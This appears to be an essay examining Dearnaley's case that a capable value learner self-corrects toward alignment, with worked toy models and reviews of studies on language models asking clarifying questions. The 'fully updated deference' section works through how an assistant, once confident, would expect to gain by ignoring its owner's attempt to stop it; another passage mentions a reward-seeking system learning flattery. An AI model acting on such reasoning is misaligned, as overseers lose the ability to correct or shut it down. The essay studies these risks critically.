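The assistant asks about the box because its designers built it to weigh questions against actions. Dearnaley thinks a sufficiently capable value learner would do this without being told. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, he considers an artificial system that can do scientific research at least as well as skilled people. His argument goes as follows:

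1. The agent is a value learner, and treats its current picture of people's values as provisional.
2. Such an agent does its job better when it knows more about human values, so it has a reason to study them whatever task it is working on.
3. An agent that can do science can already compare rival hypotheses, invent new ones and find cheap tests to separate them.
4. It also knows that each of its models works only under certain conditions, and it becomes cautious near those limits.
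5. Human values are a subject like any other. The agent will therefore test its value models as it would test a theory in chemistry, and avoid actions whose outcomes it can't yet judge.

The fourth step matters more than it may seem to, because a scientist has to know when a model no longer applies. In principle chemistry follows from quantum physics, but the calculations are usually too hard, so chemists use approximations. Biology, psychology and economics add further models, each valid only within a certain range. Dearnaley argues that a value learner must also know when its models of what people want no longer apply. A model learned from how owners treat letters and tax records is of little use in situations nobody has been in before, and a powerful agent keeps creating such situations. The agent then has to hold back or learn more about people.

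He concludes that once such agents exist, the slowest part of progress may be surveying people about what they want from the new possibilities, rather than doing the research or building. He expects it to be easier to find out which side effects people would accept from a cancer cure than how an AI could take over functions of government in a way acceptable to them.

### The basin of attraction

If better knowledge of human values helps an agent do better research on them, the agent should correct its own small errors. Dearnaley calls the set of starting points from which this happens a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. The bottom represents full alignment, where the agent decides as people would want it to if they were fully informed, thought clearly and had the benefit of hindsight.

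A small invented model shows why the starting point matters. Let e be the error in the agent's picture of human values. Each round of research removes half the error, but the error also makes the agent misread some of its evidence, which adds e²:

new error = e/2 + e²

An agent that starts with an error of 0.4 reduces it to 0.007 in ten rounds. If the error starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.66, then 0.77, and passes 1 in the fourth round. In this example, errors below 0.5 shrink and errors above it grow. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a real agent, or whether a real agent's error behaves like this at all.

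Dearnaley credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with an early discussion of the idea that value learners converge in this way. He adds that the agent needn't start as a value learner. If it is capable enough and its goals are close enough to what people want, it can work out that it ought to learn their values, or read the suggestion in the research literature and adopt it. He tried to estimate the size of the basin by listing the knowledge an agent would need to follow each step of that reasoning, and described the list as a first outline.

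In 2026 Dearnaley restated the argument in terms of a reward function that tracks its own uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the agent subtracts five standard deviations from its estimate of a plan's value. Suppose it expects a plan to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The cautious value is 10 − 5 × 3 = −5, so it doesn't go ahead. If a small, safe trial then lowers the standard deviation to 1 and leaves the estimate at 10, the cautious value rises to 5 and the agent goes ahead. A fixed penalty for unfamiliar plans would also have stopped the agent, but would have given it no reason to run the trial.

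The calculation therefore produces two results, a verdict on the plan and a priority for investigating it. Dearnaley notes that most reinforcement learning systems take a single reward number and so cannot use the second result, but an agent that can work with a list of hypotheses could. He thinks people do something similar by instinct, because they are both wary of the unknown and curious about it. He argues that any system good enough to do science must be able to estimate its own uncertainty, and that the remaining steps are fairly simple.

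### Where the motive comes from

Dearnaley acknowledges that his conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is a value learner, or close to one. He confidently predicts disaster if people instead build a research-capable system with a fixed, hand-written goal.

A system can be good at experiments without having a motive to use them to learn what people value. A system rewarded for approving clicks also benefits from understanding people, and could use the same careful tests to find out which flattery works best. It would satisfy every step of the argument except the first. Dearnaley accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence can pursue any goal. He replies that people are likely to build agents with only a small share of the possible goals. That is reasonable, but most of that share could still lie outside the basin.

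One reader questioned Dearnaley's use of the word "purpose", since people may build a system to serve them but give it a different goal. The reader asked why a system that discovered the difference would side with its builders, when it could conclude that they had made a mistake and carry on. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system to act consistently as if its purpose is to do what people would want. He suggested describing that attitude in a detailed prompt and adding examples of it to the training data, because people don't normally behave that way and the text they write contains little of it. He maintains that an agent that already has roughly this attitude will keep it when it reflects. Even if he is right, his argument applies only after the designers have instilled the attitude.

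Other readers doubted that there is a single best set of values for an agent to converge on. Dearnaley answered that the agent can make progress without one. If there are two similar end points, a poorly aligned agent can move closer to both at once, just as a driver far from two neighbouring towns can take the same road towards either. Someone has to choose between them only when the agent gets close, and Dearnaley concedes that this choice might be hard to calculate. His answer works for disagreements about detail, but less well for people whose values point in different directions from the start.

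### Errors that the experiments can't correct

An assistant with a poor starting model may misjudge the cost of the experiments meant to correct it. Suppose the assistant begins with a probability of 0.01 that the papers are private (P). The expected cost of reading them (E2) is then 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. Asking whether the owner still needs them (E1) costs 1, so the assistant reads them. If they are private, the experiment corrects its belief, but at a cost of 40. An assistant that had never thought of P would put the cost of reading at 0 and might not understand why the owner was angry.

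Dearnaley's remedy is the pessimistic costing described earlier, which uses the least favourable probabilities that are still plausible. It protects the owner in the first case if the range for P extends above 2.5%. It doesn't help in the second case, because the assistant has no harm to be pessimistic about.

An agent with limited memory may also stick with its first idea. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, modelled an experiment in which people saw a series of numbers and guessed the rule behind it. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that rule even when later numbers, such as 24, 21 and 36, suggested multiples of three. People who saw 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. A program that combined a language model with Bayesian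 updating, and tracked 70 hypotheses at a time, made the same mistakes. When the researchers cut the number of hypotheses to 20 to imitate people distracted by a second task, the program favoured early hypotheses more strongly, as those people had. A value learner that can track only a few dozen value models might likewise depend too much on the order in which it learned things about its owner.

Another reader raises a more fundamental objection. Designers of a value learner don't have to define good behaviour, but they must still define what counts as learning values correctly, including how to interpret what people do. A mistake there would affect everything the agent learned afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this objection, because no experiment on behaviour alone can show that the agent's assumptions about how values lead to behaviour are wrong. If the agent treats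 approval as proof of benefit, better experiments will only make it more certain of what earns approval. It can use experiments to correct a wrong belief about the box, but it can't be relied on to correct a wrong idea of what the owner's answers mean. The agent must therefore start with roughly right assumptions to be in any basin of attraction.

### Fully updated deference

Some designers hope that uncertainty about values will also keep an agent willing to accept correction. If a person tries to stop it, the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that this reason can stop applying, and called the problem "fully updated deference". An agent that expects to learn nothing more from people gains nothing by deferring to them. Even if it still has doubts about their values, when people can't resolve those doubts it will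 choose the action that does best on average across the values it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each is.

The box shows how this happens. The assistant is about to shred the papers, which is worth +10 if it is right and −100 if it is wrong, and the owner can still stop it. Let q be the probability that shredding is wrong, and m the probability that the owner makes the wrong call, whether by stopping a harmless shredding or allowing a harmful one. If we ignore the owner's time, leaving the decision to the owner is better when

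100 × q × (1 − m) > 10 × m × (1 − q)

The left side is the expected loss that the owner prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to the owner's mistakes. If the owner never errs, the assistant should defer whenever q is above 0. If the owner errs 10% of the time, the assistant should defer only while q is above about 1.1%. Once it has learned enough to bring q below that threshold, it expects to do better by ignoring the owner.

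In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot learning a person's utilities from stated preferences always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than making a single best guess.

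Benavoli and colleagues also point out that designers can make people look less reliable than they are by forcing them to choose between options they can't compare. Someone in that position may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the robot treats the reversal as an error. In the box example, if such reversals raised the assistant's estimate of m from 10% to 30%, it would stop deferring once q fell below 4.1% instead of 1.1%. They therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable, which the usual method of training language models on forced choices doesn't allow.

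Dearnaley doesn't regard fully updated deference as an obstacle. While a system is less capable than people, he wants it to let them shut it down easily, both to prevent mistakes and to replace it with a better version. As it becomes more capable and better aligned, he thinks it should use some discretion, so that it doesn't stop working because a small child told it to or a drunk shouted near an open microphone in the control room. Since a system might malfunction without knowing it, he suggests having several machines of different design that could shut one another down. He also expects a system with no selfish goals to accept replacement, because running it after a better version exists would waste its builders' money.

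That answer is persuasive if the system is well aligned. But an agent that misunderstands people's answers would be just as confident and would also find their objections uninformative. Using machines of different design would expose a hardware fault, but they might all share the same mistake about people.

Alternatively, designers could make deference a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues propose a ranking in which obeying an instruction to shut down takes priority over any gain from the task, however large. An agent with this ranking obeys even when it is sure that the person is wrong. It would also obey the drunk at the microphone, unless the designers specified who may give the order. The researchers note that such a ranking is hard to learn from preference data, so an agent is unlikely to learn it from its own experiments.

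### How often language models ask

Studies of language models offer some evidence on two parts of Dearnaley's argument: that capable systems have the skills to test hypotheses, and that they will use those skills without being told. The studies so far involve small tasks in which asking a question takes at most a little effort or one turn. None tests a system that does independent research or shows what such a system would want.

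Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, their assistant that asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks, with general reasoning agents. These agents used ReAct, a common method in which a language model writes out its reasoning before each step and decides whether to ask. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini this way at five levels of reasoning effort on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Above the low setting, it very rarely asked for clarification. More effort improved its answers only slightly and inconsistently, and they remained less accurate than REVOIR's. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to check whether they have understood the request.

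An agent can sometimes do well while asking few questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations in one answer. For the Santa question, it listed four versions of the film, with an actor for each. Its direct answers scored higher than those of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring system didn't penalise irrelevant material. Covering several interpretations works for text because the user can skip the parts that don't apply, but it doesn't work when an assistant has to choose between incompatible actions, such as shredding a box of papers or keeping it.

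The agents also adjusted poorly to the situation. With a small Llama model, ReAct asked 3.8 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 4.5 when the user could correct a wrong answer, even though questions are less necessary when correction is possible. REVOIR asked fewer in that case. When simulated users became more dismissive, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", ReAct's accuracy visibly declined, while REVOIR's held up.

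Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest a possible reason for such behaviour. Developers train reasoning models to produce the one answer that earns the most reward, whereas good inquiry requires keeping many plausible answers in mind. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results with REVOIR. If it is right, greater reasoning ability won't lead to more inquiry unless training rewards inquiry.

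### What added calculation and training change

Researchers can add a Bayesian calculation to a language model without changing the model itself. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did this with GPT-4, now an old model, in an online shopping task. Their program treated each product as a hypothesis about what the customer wanted. GPT-4 proposed questions and estimated how well each product fitted each possible answer, and the program asked the question with the highest expected information gain. The program chose more informative questions than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompts or with ReAct, and was more likely to find the product the customer preferred. The researchers call this a proof of concept because it requires a complete list of products, and there is no equivalent list of what people value.

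Calculating the information gain of many questions at every turn is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the model to choose informative questions itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on games of 20 Questions. A question earned up to 1 point for its expected information gain, with the full point going to a yes/no question that split the remaining candidates in half. A correct guess earned 5 points, and any other turn lost 1.

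The researchers then tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories left out of training. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. In two of four comparisons, the trained models outperformed a program that calculates information gain during play. The program took 25 to 36 times as long. Untrained models rarely named a specific animal or plant, so the first half of training rewarded only correct guesses. The smaller model learned to guess earlier, which may explain part of its improvement. Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate this effect from that of better questions.

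They also gave the trained models a medical task, in which a model questions a simulated patient before it answers a multiple-choice question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of confident wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and its rate of confident wrong answers rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. Hartmann and colleagues see the smaller model's results as a sign that the strategy carries over. This is weak support for a general skill, because the accuracy gain was less than one point and did not appear in the larger model.

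### A skill that did not transfer

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy both the questions and the beliefs of a small Bayesian program. The model wrote down its beliefs before each step. In the first of three puzzles, it had 18 queries to work out three hidden logic circuits. In the second, it had to find a secret word from coloured feedback on each guess. The third was a small version of value learning. A simulated user gave hidden weights to eight attributes of films, and the model could ask ten questions of the form "Would you prefer this film or that one?" before recommending one of 40 other films.

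| Puzzle | Untrained model | Trained on this puzzle | Bayesian program | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| User's favourite film recommended | 3% | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 30.0 |

On the two puzzles that allow a comparison, the trained model did better than the strongest language model with published results. The film it recommended was on average 10% of the way down the user's ranking, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Good questions mattered, since the model found the favourite film only 18% of the time when the program it copied asked questions at random.

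Asking good questions and drawing the right conclusion from the answers were separate abilities. A version trained to copy only the program's questions and final choices recommended the favourite film 8.5% of the time. It did no better when the researchers gave it the program's questions and answers. But when a Bayesian calculation drew the conclusion from the answers to this version's own questions, the rate rose to 30.5%. The untrained model showed a similar gap in the word puzzle. Its first three guesses narrowed the possibilities to a single word in 80% of games, yet it went on guessing for an average of 32 turns. A value learner with this weakness could ask its owner excellent questions and still draw the wrong conclusions from the answers.

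The trained model was also bad at recovering from its own mistakes. In the word puzzle, it listed the words that were still possible. Two versions of the model, trained on the same examples, played 400 games each, and in 15 of the 800 games they wrongly crossed out the secret word. They put it back on the list in only one of those 15. Usually they repeated a wrong guess until their turns ran out. The Bayesian program never made this mistake, so their training included no examples of correcting it. For a learner that is supposed to improve itself from an imperfect start, this may be a more serious fault than choosing a question poorly.

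Li and colleagues then trained the model on two puzzles and tested it on the third. It did not do measurably better than the untrained model (last column of the table). After training on films and words, it asked worse questions about circuits. Its queries contained enough information to identify the circuits in 5% of games, compared with 46% for the untrained model. It chose inputs with many ones, although these revealed less about the circuits. It seemed to have carried over this preference from the other puzzles, where it was useful.

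In another test, the researchers trained models to rank eight possible questions by expected information gain. They decided in advance that the skill would count as transferable if it helped on an unseen puzzle in at least two of the three combinations. It didn't meet the standard in any of them. Each condition had only one training run, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about a system that can do science. Such a system would need a general ability to recognise a good experiment, and Dearnaley assumes it has one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent skilled in the laboratory will be equally good at finding out what people want.

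A direct test of his claim would need a system that can do research on its own. Experimenters could give it a task like clearing out the box, say nothing about asking questions, and make one of the available experiments informative but harmful. They could then see whether it investigated and, if so, which experiment it chose.
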